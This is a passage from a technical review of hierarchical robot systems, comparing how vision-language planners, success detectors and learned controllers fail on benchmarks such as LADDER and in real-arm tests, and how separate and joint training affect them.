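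Adding one or two demonstrations of each task helped at least as much as the correction. On four of the new real-robot tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each and 22 of 40 with two. With the correction added, those totals rose to 8, 20 and 30.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, added such variety without recording more robots. They took existing recordings and had a VLM suggest what else the robot could have done at certain moments. If a robot was putting corn in a pot near a plate, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". The VLM or a second model reduced the task to a simple command, and a controller trained on such commands produced a short sequence of matching actions. The same image then appeared in the training data with several instructions and different actions for each, which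 raises the entropy in Lian and colleagues' inequality.

In a sample of the labels for a wheeled robot, human checkers judged only about 60% of the descriptions of what the robot had done to be correct, and 70% of the invented alternatives. The extra data still raised that robot's success rate at following instructions by 27 percentage points. It also roughly doubled a real robot arm's success rate when there were other objects on the table. When there was only one plausible object to handle, arms trained with and without the extra data did about equally well, so a test without distractors would not have shown the improvement.

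### Following the word to the wrong place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper instead of counting successes. In one test they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. The new instruction made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT and two other models, which still went to where the old task's object stood.

π0 and two related models did change direction when the instruction changed. But they usually went to the place where the newly requested object had stood during training, even though something else was there now. They had learned to connect the object's name with a location. It is as if a robot had always found the spoons in the upper drawer and went on opening it when asked for spoons, after someone had moved them to the middle one.

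Another test moved the requested object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper at the old location. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Its *attention* weights, which measure how strongly one part of the input draws on another, linked the object's name to the correct part of the image. The model could apparently locate the object and still send the arm elsewhere.

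To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside the network. The instruction can influence π0.5's actions directly or through the image, by marking the part that shows the named object. Their stricter count excluded reaches to places where another task's object had stood in training, which reduced the 42 successes to 29.

| Connection blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
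| None | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction directly to the actions | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image guides the arm to the object, and the direct route pulls it back to the old location. When the direct route was blocked in the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so a standard test can't detect the conflict.

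This result is a problem for the idea of making a robot more obedient by strengthening its response to language as a whole, as Fang and colleagues did. Strengthening both routes also strengthens the pull towards the old location. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust them separately each time the controller refines its actions:

$$\tilde v = v + c\,v_{\text{image}} - v_{\text{direct}}.$$

Here $v$ is the controller's usual refinement. Blocking the image route removes $v_{\text{image}}$ from it, and blocking the direct route removes $v_{\text{direct}}$. The constant $c$ sets how much to amplify the image route. In the moved-object tests of a larger benchmark, the share of attempts that reached the object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

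Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly repeated the old task, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to where the newly requested object used to be. Part of this difference may come from how the studies measured the robot's behavior. If the old target now stands in the requested object's former place, a robot that goes there will pick up the old target and appear to have ignored the new instruction.

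### Words the controller never learned

A planner can also use a word that the controller didn't learn in training. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the planner correctly identifies a screw on the table and sends "grasp the screw", but the controller picks up something else. Screws are never mentioned in Bridge, the collection of robot demonstrations used to train the controller. The planner detects the mistake and has the arm drop the object. But if it can only send subtasks in words, it can only repeat "grasp the screw", and the controller makes the same mistake again.

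Their solution, which they call a Steerable Policy, is a controller that accepts six styles of command:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "Move left" |
| Gripper path | Move from one pixel position to another |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given pixel position |
| Combination | Move left from one position to the carrot at another |

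When the planner specifies a point, it can identify the screw itself, and the controller only has to grasp whatever is at that position. The controller may be able to do this because screws resemble objects it has already handled.

Bridge came with about 38,000 task descriptions. To get the other styles, Chen and colleagues had one model name the objects in each video, another track them from frame to frame, and a third locate the gripper. Gemini 2.0 then divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and rewrote each subtask in all the styles, producing nearly two million commands. During training, the controller received a randomly chosen command for each frame. The robot's movements in the data stayed the same.

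A person first acted as the planner for a real robot arm, giving commands at least two seconds apart. With all six styles of command available, the person completed nearly every task. Points and gripper paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motions worked best for tasks that depended on left and right.

Gemini 3.0 then served as the planner on tasks with several steps. It received the history of its commands and the resulting images, so it could change the style of its commands when one failed. The figures are average progress through the steps of each task.

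| System | Screw onto plate | Hammer onto towel | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA without a planner | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Planner limited to subtasks in words | 30% | 60% | 64% |
| Planner free to choose a style, without reasoning | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Planner free to choose a style, with reasoning | 80% | 80% | 84% |

On the screw task, the planner that could use only words did worse than no planner, although each task had few trials. Across all ten tasks, letting the planner choose its style of command added 20 points, with standard errors of about 4 and 5 points for the two averages. On a separate set of mostly single-step tasks, a smaller planner trained to write these commands reached 84.6% success, compared with 50.5% for an ordinary OpenVLA controller trained on the same demonstrations. A version with π0.5 as the controller reached 83.7%, compared with 61.3% for ordinary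 π0.5.

Adding more styles of command doesn't guarantee that the controller will follow them. When told to "move left" with an empty gripper, the controller tends to move left and down towards something it could pick up, because that is what usually happened in the demonstrations. If there are two objects on the left, it may move towards either. In one trial, the planner pointed at a banana and the arm went for a different one, so the planner switched to motion commands.

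### Plans the controller cannot carry out

The robot may also go to the right object and then fail. Fang and colleagues found that in the part of their benchmark about spatial instructions, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 34.4%. They point out that their correction can't create a skill that the controller doesn't have.

SayCan addressed this problem directly by estimating the chance of success, but many newer systems have no similar estimate. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their planner and controller learn about each other's abilities only through the training examples. Xie and colleagues require each waypoint to be at most 32 actions away, but the planner can still choose a movement that would hit something.

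Chen and colleagues attribute most of their system's remaining failures to the planner's limited knowledge of the controller. Sometimes the planner gave the correct next step, but the controller picked up the object it had just put down, probably because of a pattern in its training data. A command to move away without grasping anything would often have worked, but the planner rarely discovered this. So whether the controller could carry out a plan depended partly on how the planner worded it.

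To separate the causes, a researcher can remove the object that the robot is used to handling. Fang and colleagues did this for the spatial tasks and kept the instructions the same. Averaged over their three controllers, the results changed as follows:

| Outcome | Usual target present | Usual target removed |
|---|---|---|
| Never touched the named object | 61.0% | 35.6% |
| Touched it but didn't complete the task | 19.0% | 24.4% |
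| Completed the task | 20.0% | 40.0% |

About 25 attempts in 100 that had missed the named object now reached it. In those cases, the controller could apparently find the object but had learned to ignore its name when the usual target was present. That figure may be too high, because a robot with fewer objects to choose from is more likely to touch the right one by chance. The 24.4% that touched the object but didn't complete the task mostly failed in execution. The remaining 35.6% could be due to words the controllers never learned or to other habits that removing one object didn't disrupt.

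Having the planner point at the target can help with those last cases. If a robot opens the wrong drawer when the planner writes "middle" but the right one when the planner points at the middle handle, the robot has the necessary skill and the problem is the word. The researcher can then use the same word with an unfamiliar cabinet, where the robot has no habit of opening a particular drawer, to find out whether the controller never learned "middle" or learned to ignore it.

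## Failure counts from complete robot systems

To estimate how often lost goals stop robots from finishing their tasks, researchers run a whole system many times and assign each failure to one of its parts. Having a planner point at a handle can help explain why one robot opened the wrong drawer, but it can't provide this estimate. The results depend heavily on the success detector's output.

### The verdict loop

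Inner Monologue, a system from 2022, gave written feedback to a language model that was planning for a robot. The feedback included verdicts from a success detector, descriptions of the scene and comments from people. The language model needed no further training to use it, and the robot completed considerably more instructions. Many later systems run a similar loop:

1. The planner sends a subgoal, such as "open the middle drawer".
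2. The controller acts until it finishes or runs out of time.
3. A success detector examines the camera images and returns a verdict, sometimes with a critique.
4. The planner sends the next subgoal if the verdict is "done". Otherwise it repeats the subgoal or changes the plan.

A robot that has to fetch a spoon from the middle drawer might open the upper one instead. If the detector reports this step as done, the planner sends "pick up the spoon", which would be sensible if the middle drawer were open. The controller reaches into the wrong drawer, and the planner bases every later subgoal on an incorrect state. If the detector reports "not done" when the middle drawer is already open, the planner repeats "open the middle drawer", which wastes time and may cause the robot to undo its own work.

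The effect of false verdicts adds up over a long task. Let $p$ be the chance that the controller completes a subgoal in one attempt, and $f$ the chance that the detector passes a failed attempt. If the detector never misses a success and the robot retries until an attempt passes, the chance that a subgoal marked "done" really is done is

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

A task with five subgoals then succeeds with probability $q^5$. The table uses a false-positive rate of 10%.

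| Controller's success per attempt | Task success, one attempt per subgoal, no verdicts | Task success with verdicts | Fifth subgoal starts from a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 88% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 62% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 19% | 74% |

Verdicts help all three robots, but the same detector is much less reliable with a clumsy controller, because it checks more failed attempts and has more chances to pass one by mistake. If the detector also misses 40% of successes and each repeated attempt undoes the finished work, the 62% in the middle row falls to 46%.

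Some systems have no separate detector and must work out from the current image which steps are finished. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to turn on a radio. Once the robot had picked the radio up, π0.5 predicted "place the radio on the table" as the next subtask, skipping the button press. When the researchers added a planner that kept a short written record of completed steps, pressing the button remained the next subtask. The robot then completed 40% of the stages on average, up from 30%. It pressed the button in only 10% of attempts, because the record helped the planner choose the right step but did not make the controller better at pressing buttons.

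### Ten systems on the same 145 tasks

*LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark for finding out why long tasks fail. It has 145 simulated tasks for two kinds of robot arm. Each task has 1 to 10 subgoals, each of which is to pick up one object and put it somewhere. Some tasks are as simple as putting a carrot on a plate. Others specify an order, exclude certain objects or require the robot to move an object more than once. Longer tasks mostly add subgoals to a shorter task in the same scene, so the number of subgoals changes while the basic skill stays the same.

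The researchers ran ten systems for 2,024 attempts each. Six used a learned controller:

- The controller alone received the full instruction.
- Two planners sent one subgoal at a time without checking the result. One moved on after a fixed time, and the other did so mainly when the gripper had closed and opened again.
- A third planner used the same gripper signal but asked a VLM whether the subgoal was done before moving on.
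- VoLo, an existing system, had a VLM check progress at regular intervals and rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure.
- A reference system took perfectly correct subgoals and verdicts from the simulator.

The other four use programmed movements or a motion planner instead of a learned controller. CaP-X writes a Python program, and TiPToP computes a whole plan and carries it out without checking. PSP-Agent calls tools such as "pick and place", which check their own results. GPT-Policy has GPT-6 Astra choose one tool call at a time.

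The next table gives the share of attempts in which each system completed the whole task. The last two columns are averages over the benchmark's three parts. "Planner or verdict" counts subgoals for which a decision on the planner's side, such as moving on too soon, made the loss final.

| System | Tasks completed | Subgoals lost | Lost to planner or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 11.0% | 68.2% | – |
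| Timer, no verdict | 18.4% | 58.2% | 43.5% |
| Gripper signal, no verdict | 21.7% | 55.5% | 33.0% |
| Gripper signal and VLM verdict | 25.0% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| VoLo | 25.3% | 52.6% | 13.8% |
| Correct subgoals and verdicts | 29.6% | 50.5% | 4.1% |
| TiPToP | 9.4% | 86.0% | 50.9% |
| CaP-X | 25.0% | 60.7% | Not logged |
| PSP-Agent | 40.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Policy | 62.0% | 18.2% | Not logged |

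The reference system tests the effect of replacing every message with a correct one. It still lost 4.1% of its subgoals through its own decisions, nearly always by setting an unfinished subgoal aside and never returning to it. Its task completion rate was only 4.2 to 4.5 percentage points higher than those of the two systems that used VLM verdicts, so most of their failures would have happened even if every subgoal and verdict had been right. The learned controller completed 85.4% of tasks with a single subgoal, but in longer tasks it often wandered without reaching the object. More time would probably not have helped much, since half of the failed attempts completed no further subgoal after the first 28% of the time allowed.

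This is strong evidence that the handoff doesn't cause most robot failures, at least on tasks like these. Most of the instructions named every object, so the planner rarely had to guess what the user meant. The tasks also involved no drawers or other moving furniture. A request such as "tidy up before my guests arrive" would give the planner more chances to choose the wrong subgoals.

A controller may also disregard correct messages. In one part of the benchmark, π0.5 working alone failed 15.4% of its subgoals by putting the object in the wrong place, usually the wrong container. This fell to 1.3% when it got correct subgoals and verdicts, which gave it short instructions and the chance to try again. When the arm never reached an object, we can't tell from the counts whether the controller lacked the skill or ignored the object's name.

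Tests on real arms produced the same ranking of the three systems. On tasks with several subgoals, a WidowX arm succeeded in 1.2% of attempts with the controller alone, 31.0% with VLM verdicts and 76.2% with PSP-Agent. On a Franka arm the figures were 5.6%, 58.3% and 75.0%. The Franka comparison is slightly biased towards PSP-Agent. On one task, the researchers ran PSP-Agent twice and left out the first run, in which it failed all 12 attempts. They recorded no reason for the repeat. They also allowed PSP-Agent more steps than the other systems on that task.

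### How well planners recognise a finished step

The researchers also tested ten VLMs without a moving robot. Each model wrote plans for 145 scenes. It then looked at 562 frames from recorded attempts, judged whether particular subgoals were finished, described the state of the whole task, and chose the next subgoal. The simulator supplied the correct answers. The table gives some of the results.

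| Model | Correct plan | Finished subgoals recognised | Unfinished subgoals recognised | Whole state correct | Valid next subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 70.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 90.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 69.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 72.8% | 86.4% | 56.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 71.1% | 86.4% | 53.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.3% | 68.6% | 87.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% |
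| Qwen3-VL 2B | 75.2% | 68.2% | 34.1% | 9.3% | 58.9% |

The larger models rarely broke an instruction into the wrong subgoals, but they had much more trouble telling which ones were already complete. ER 2 marked only 2.2% of unfinished subgoals as complete but missed 46% of finished ones, while GPT-6 Astra marked 13.6% of unfinished subgoals as complete and missed 28.9% of finished ones.

In the five-subgoal example, with a controller that succeeds half the time, 90% of tasks would succeed with ER 2's false-positive rate and 53% with GPT-6 Astra's. ER 2 would order an average of about four needless repeats per task, and GPT-6 Astra about two. These estimates assume that repeats do no harm and that the model's errors are independent from one look at the scene to the next. If the arm keeps hiding the object, the model may make the same mistake each time.

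Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether subgoals were finished in the main simulations. Over 23,145 checks, it recognised 61.8% of finished subgoals, and 11.4% of its "done" verdicts were false. Its false-positive rate on the recorded frames, meaning the share of unfinished subgoals it called done, was only 3.4%. This is compatible with the 11.4% because the controller often failed, which left many unfinished subgoals to misjudge. If 30% of the checks had come after real successes, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would have made about one in nine "done" verdicts false.

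This system lost 3.4% of its subgoals because of false "done" verdicts. It lost another 2.4% because the planner was still repeating a finished subgoal when time ran out and so never sent the later one. Both figures are small compared with the 53.1% of subgoals lost in total.

ER 2's accuracy matters outside the benchmark because Google DeepMind offers the model for directing robots. The benchmark and the developers' own test of how well ER 2 judges progress both used recordings, so neither can show how often a mistaken judgment causes a task to fail for robots working in homes or factories. Measuring that would require a developer to publish the number of tasks attempted, the number that failed and the cause of each failure. The failure counts in this section come from simulators and laboratories.

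### When the controller is no longer the main problem

The controller is less of a bottleneck in PSP-Agent. Its programmed movements worked more often than the learned controller's, but it wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete and never finished them. These account for 44% of the subgoals it failed to complete. Other decisions on the planner's side, such as stopping too early, raise that share to 65%.

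PSP-Agent mostly checks its movements with depth images and the width of the gripper. For example, it tests whether a grasped object has left its starting position, which can also be true of an object the robot has knocked aside. After the agent works through its list, a VLM looks at the scene again and plans anything still missing, but the VLM can also end the task too soon. The researchers' instructions to the VLM mention a two-subgoal test in which the robot stood still for 57% of the steps because the agent treated the task as finished with a third of the subgoals undone.

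*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) introduces Pigey, a system that combines two kinds of check. After a grasp, a sensor measures whether the gripper is holding anything, and a VLM checks the image to determine whether it is the right object. If the sensor reads an empty gripper, the system records a failure even if the grasping software reported success. If the robot has picked up the wrong object, the planner has the robot put it back on the table.

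On a real robot, π0.5 almost never completed tasks that required reasoning when it got the full instruction directly. With Pigey, its success rate on these tasks rose to over 90%. In simulated tests with altered objects, positions and goals, the average success rate rose from 12.8% to 53.3%. Pigey could also use grasping tools that π0.5 alone lacked, so better subgoals and verdicts may not explain the whole gain.

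Galanti and colleagues chose tasks that tested reasoning, such as finding a doll hidden under a box or putting only the safe objects in a bowl. The movements were fairly easy, so better planning could help a lot. *LADDER* used clearer instructions but required many successful grasps in a row. The studies therefore support different conclusions about the main bottleneck without contradicting each other.

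Schakkal, Zandonati and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation*, had a Unitree G1 humanoid robot carry a bag from one table to another. GPT-4o chose the sequence of skills, and about once a second a smaller vision-language model watched a short clip and answered "completed" or "in progress". "Failed" was not an option, so a robot that had missed the bag seemed to be still trying.

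The robot succeeded in 29 of 40 trials, or 73%. In separate tests, picking up the bag had worked in 27 of 30 trials and placing it in 25 of 30. If the two steps succeeded or failed independently, both would succeed 75% of the time, so the planner and the verdicts seem to have added few failures. However, 40 trials are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

Schakkal and colleagues found failures at three levels and ranked them by frequency without giving the counts. Skills failed most often, usually because the bag was in an unfamiliar position. Premature "completed" verdicts were the second most common failure, for example when the bag was resting on the edge of the table. Bad plans were third. There were 11 failures, each with one label, so at most five were premature verdicts.

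A robot that drives around a kitchen has another handoff that can fail. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a planner and a VLA five times on each of 20 simulated tasks, which had between 2 and 15 steps. The VLA succeeded in 80% of single-step tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of the 100 attempts. That gap isn't by itself evidence of a handoff problem, because seven independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would all succeed only 21% of the time.

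The researchers then examined the 81 failures. They assigned 17 to planning, 21 to driving or parking the robot, and 43 to handling objects. In some of the parking failures, the robot reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where its arm couldn't easily do the next step. The navigation system had followed its instruction, but the instruction left out something the next step needed.

Without retraining the VLA, Wang and colleagues gave the planner summaries of demonstrations and a searchable record of earlier images. They also added tools to correct the robot's position before a grasp and to adjust its hand. Success rose to 47%, and on new starting arrangements it rose from 18% to 49%. The hand adjustment improves execution, so only part of the gain comes from better messages. Still, the gain shows that, despite the 43 handling failures, the system could improve without a better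 VLA.

### Faulty robot code and the value of a critique

A language model can also direct a robot by writing a program that calls movement and perception functions. Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, tested this with 216 combinations of task, instruction and language model, running each combination 50 times. They found four kinds of faulty program:

- Some programs couldn't run because the model had added explanations or forbidden commands.
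- Others put the steps in the wrong order, such as opening the gripper before carrying the rubbish to the bin.
- Some sent the arm to a place it couldn't reach.
- Others brought the gripper to the right place at the wrong angle, so it knocked over the bottle it was supposed to open.

The first kind was most common with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-turbo, both weak models by current standards. Steps in the wrong order were especially common when the instruction named only an object and an action, such as "throw the rubbish". Adding the purpose, "drop the rubbish into the bin", raised average success on that task from 50% to 59%, and adding conditions as well raised it to 69%. Part of the second increase may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted it as a success if the model recognised that an object was out of reach and explained that it couldn't finish.

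Ying and colleagues also tested whether a critique helped. After a failure, they gave the language model its old program, a description of what had gone wrong and guidance on how to repair it. They report improvements of up to 35% over the success rate of a single attempt, but a second attempt without any critique might have produced some of that gain. The experimenters supplied the failed program and the diagnosis by hand, so the result supports giving a planner an accurate critique but doesn't show that another language model would write one.

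A critic can share the planner's mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studied language-model agents rather than robots, traced "incorrect verification" to five kinds of underlying error. In one, the verifier used the same inputs as the agent and repeated its wrong decision. In another, it approved an invented fact. In a third, an earlier handoff had already corrupted the task, so the verifier approved a good solution to the wrong problem.

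Suppose a planner chooses the wrong drawer in 10 of 100 plans. A critic that independently catches 80% of mistakes leaves 2. If the critic misreads the instruction as the planner did in 6 of the 10 cases and catches 80% of the other 4, about 7 remain. Asking the same model to check its plans may therefore catch far fewer mistakes than its average accuracy suggests.

An outside check, such as Pigey's gripper sensor, doesn't share these mistakes, but its scope is narrower. The sensor can detect an empty hand, but not whether a handle in the hand belongs to the middle drawer. For that, the system still relies on a model that interprets both the instruction and the image. The tests of VLMs on recorded frames measure part of this ability, recognising a finished step, but they don't measure whether a model can spot a bad plan before the robot moves.

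### Failures with more than one cause

All these counts depend on rules for assigning blame. Suppose the controller opens the wrong drawer, the detector reports success and the planner moves on. Either a better controller or a better detector would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest error that the system never corrected, so they would blame the controller. *LADDER* looks first for a decision by the planner or verifier that made the failure final, so it would blame the detector's report of success.

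The benchmark's results show how misleading such a label can be. Adding VLM verdicts to the planner with the gripper signal cut the share of subgoals lost to its decisions from 33.0% to 7.1%, but the total share lost fell by only 2.4 points. Without verdicts, the planner moved on from subgoals that the controller would probably have failed anyway, and these counted as planner failures. When the planner had verdicts, it kept trying, so the losses counted as controller failures instead.

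Counting only lost subgoals also misses some failures. A robot can complete every required subgoal but do them in the wrong order or move an object it was told to leave alone. The simulator's test of whether an object was in place matched a separate check of its logged position in only 73% of 504 sampled cases, so some of the placements recorded as slightly off target may have been correct.

Other studies classify failures differently. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which robots have to search for information, classifies each failure by the first rule that fits in an ordered list. If a robot doesn't open a drawer far enough to see inside, the benchmark counts this as a failure of execution. It attributes an unnoticed error to a wrong decision if the cameras had shown the agent the evidence it needed, and to missing evidence if they hadn't.

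When an agent gets stuck in a loop, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps sending essentially the same command despite repeated errors. If the planner tries sensible alternatives and they all fail, the paper attributes the failure to the controller, which carries out the commands. A robot that can't grip the middle handle would therefore count as a planner failure or a controller failure depending on how the planner responded.

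People can apply such rules consistently. In a sample of 30 failures from the kitchen study, three reviewers gave the same label in 26 cases. But they were checking labels that an AI system had suggested, which may have made them more likely to agree. Their agreement also doesn't show that fixing the blamed part would have made the task succeed.

Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside all the listed parts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined a widely used set of failure records and found the same software crash in 26 of 58 runs with hand-built agents. In 25 of these, the surrounding software supplied the final answer after the crash. The records still attributed 4 of these failures to the planner and 21 to another agent.

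The test may also omit part of the goal. *Embodied Playground* (2026) reviewed 645 failures on its own robot benchmark and found that incompletely disclosed rules or thresholds affected 574 of them. In some tasks, for example, the robot failed for touching something too hard, but nobody had told the agent the limit. The failure labels record what ended each attempt, but they can't establish whether the agent, the controller or the simulator was responsible.

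## Comparisons of separate and joint training

When a robot opens the wrong drawer and a detector approves the action, the cause may be a mismatch between the two components. If they are mismatched because developers trained them separately, training them together should help.

Suppose a user asks for a spoon, and both the upper and middle drawers contain spoons. The gripper from the earlier examples opens the upper drawer 90% of the time and the middle one 60% of the time. A planner that picks either drawer at random succeeds 75% of the time. A planner that has learned from this gripper's results picks the upper drawer and succeeds 90% of the time.

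But if the user wants a spoon from the middle drawer and the training reward accepts any spoon, the planner learns to write "open the upper drawer" for that request too. Joint training fits the components to each other and to the reward, so it can't correct a reward that leaves out what the user asked for.

### Three degrees of joint training

Developers can connect the planner's training to the controller in three ways:

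- They can tell the planner what the controller can do, for example by listing commands that work or by supplying estimates of success, as in SayCan.
- They can train the planner on the controller's results, so that it learns to avoid subgoals that this controller rarely reaches.
- They can train both through one objective, such as winning a game, so that each result changes the planner and the controller together.

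Adaptation can also run the other way, with a frozen planner and a controller that learns to follow it.

### The moving-target problem

If the planner and controller learn at the same time, the planner's experience goes out of date. Suppose the planner commands the robot's hand to rise 10 cm to the middle handle, but the untrained controller raises it only 5 cm. The planner's records then include a failed 10 cm command, but after more practice the controller might respond quite differently to the same command. As Murphy explains, this makes it hard to determine whether a result changed because of the planner's choice or because the controller changed.

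Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a remedy called HIRO. Its planner learns from the task reward and periodically sets a target $g_t$, a desired change in the robot's state $s_t$. The controller gets a separate reward for coming close to that target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert .$$

Before the planner learns from an old record, HIRO relabels it. It replaces the old target with a target $\tilde g$ that would make the present controller $\mu$ act most nearly as the old one did, which means making this sum small:

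$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The $a_i$ are the recorded actions, and $\tilde g_i$ is what remains of the new target at step $i$. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original target, the change that actually happened, and eight random targets near that change.

If the controller now covers 80% of any distance the planner requests, the hand would rise 5 cm when the planner asks for 6.25 cm. The request in the old record should therefore be 6.25 cm. A simpler method, HAC, would record 5 cm, the distance the hand rose, as if the controller were perfect. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) argues that such labels don't suit the current controller.

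On a simulated four-legged robot, HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts and got past a movable block in 92%. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the controller first on random targets, then freezing it and training only the planner. This keeps the controller from changing while the planner learns, but it did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needed different movements at different stages. On a simpler task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, the frozen controller did better than HIRO.

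### Learning from failed attempts

A planner can learn about likely failures without any joint training. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents VINE, in which the planner and controller start from the same network but train independently on separate data. People steered a robot through each task. The planner learned from both the successful and failed attempts, and the controller only from the successful ones.

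Before the robot moves, VINE's planner builds a tree of possible plans. Each branch is a subgoal followed by a prediction of how the objects will then be arranged. The planner estimates each plan's chance of reaching the goal before an irrecoverable failure, and sends the controller the plan with the highest estimate. One task is to put an item into a drawer that already holds a box or can, which the robot can push aside, take out or leave. The other is to insert several plugs into a power strip.

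| Planner | Plugs, familiar | Plugs, new | Drawer, familiar | Drawer, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0 alone) | 68.9% | 26.7% | 73.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown failures | 71.1% | 33.3% | 73.8% | 57.5% |
| VINE, one plan, no failure data | 73.3% | 24.4% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| VINE, tree search, no failure data | 71.1% | 28.9% | 73.2% | 52.5% |
| VINE, tree search with failure data | 80.0% | 42.2% | 80.0% | 67.5% |

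The last two rows differ in how the planner scores its plans. Without failure data, it relies on its own confidence. Learning from failures raised success by 7 to 15 percentage points. The plug figures are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 attempts each, so successes on new arrangements would have risen from 13 to 19. That gain could be due to chance, but success rose in all four comparisons.

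The estimates aren't quite the probabilities that Park and colleagues describe. They intend their training formula to discourage overestimates, but it weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3, which has the opposite effect. For a single step that succeeds half the time, the formula favours an estimate of

$$\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=0.7 .$$

The inflated numbers rank single steps in the right order, so the planner can still choose well. But the numbers would mislead a developer who used them to decide whether the robot should attempt the task at all.

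In these tasks, the planner learned when a robot fails under human control, but the controller may fail in different situations. A further experiment came closer to training the planner on the controller's own results. The researchers recorded 600 attempts by π0 on four simpler tasks and retrained the system with them. Average success rose only from 38.9% to 40.6%, and on one task it fell from 79.1% to 70.8%. The four tasks offered no real choice between sequences of subgoals, so they were a poor test of whether planning had improved.

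### Components that share only pictures

*Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the components even further. The planner in its system, DreamCan, is a 5-billion-parameter video model that generates a short series of subgoal images. A 0.1-billion-parameter controller turns these images into actions. Nothing else passes between the two networks, and training one never adjusts the other.

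The planner learns from frames that an algorithm selects from recordings of the task. The algorithm looks for frames that are easy to reach from one another and end close to success. It measures *reachability* as

$$R(s_i,s_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau_{ij}}\big],$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the number of steps needed to get from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$. Each pair of neighbouring frames costs $-\log R$, and the last frame earns credit for progress, which the system usually estimates with a version of Robometer. There is also a penalty for uneven spacing.

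In one recording, a robot grasps a nut, drops it and grasps it again 107 steps after the first grasp. A score based only on elapsed time would rate the second grasp at 0.004, as if it were very hard to reach from the first. The learned reachability is 0.80, so the algorithm can skip the fumble. The spacing penalty spreads the frames out, which reachability alone wouldn't do. If every movement took a fixed number of steps, a direct path would score the same overall wherever its frames fell. Adding the penalty raised success on the long LIBERO tasks from 83.8% to 91.2%.

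The next table compares planners that direct controllers of the same design. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. In the packing task, a real two-armed robot packs combinations of objects that were not in its training data.

| Planner's message | Push-T | LIBERO, long tasks | Packing, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Sentences | 62% | 75.6% | – |
| Full video | 70% | 84.0% | 5% |
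| Evenly spaced images | 72% | 82.4% | 20% |
| Selected images | 86% | 91.2% | 65% |

Choosing better subgoals therefore helped a lot without joint training. However, both components learned from the same kind of robot doing the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that DreamCan's planner could direct an unrelated controller. Reachability also describes what happened in the recordings, and Gao, Huang and colleagues assume that the controller's abilities are broadly similar to those recorded.

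Lingbot-VA, a 5.3-billion-parameter model that learns to predict video and actions together, scored higher, with 89.0% on Push-T and 98.5% on the long tasks. It had much more pretraining on robot tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training either.

### Holding the tasks and models fixed

A fairer test changes how the planning and acting parts are connected and keeps the rest as similar as possible. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several robot systems built around the same family of vision-language models. One design uses a single network to plan and act, while another uses a separate network for each job, with no training signal passing between them. Across six sets of tasks, the separate networks generally matched or beat the combined one, though they were slower to train and run.

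The separate controller got extra image and language features, which may have helped it. Both designs also learned only by imitating demonstrations. The result is evidence that planning and control don't have to share a network, but it doesn't test whether a planner benefits from seeing the controller's failures.

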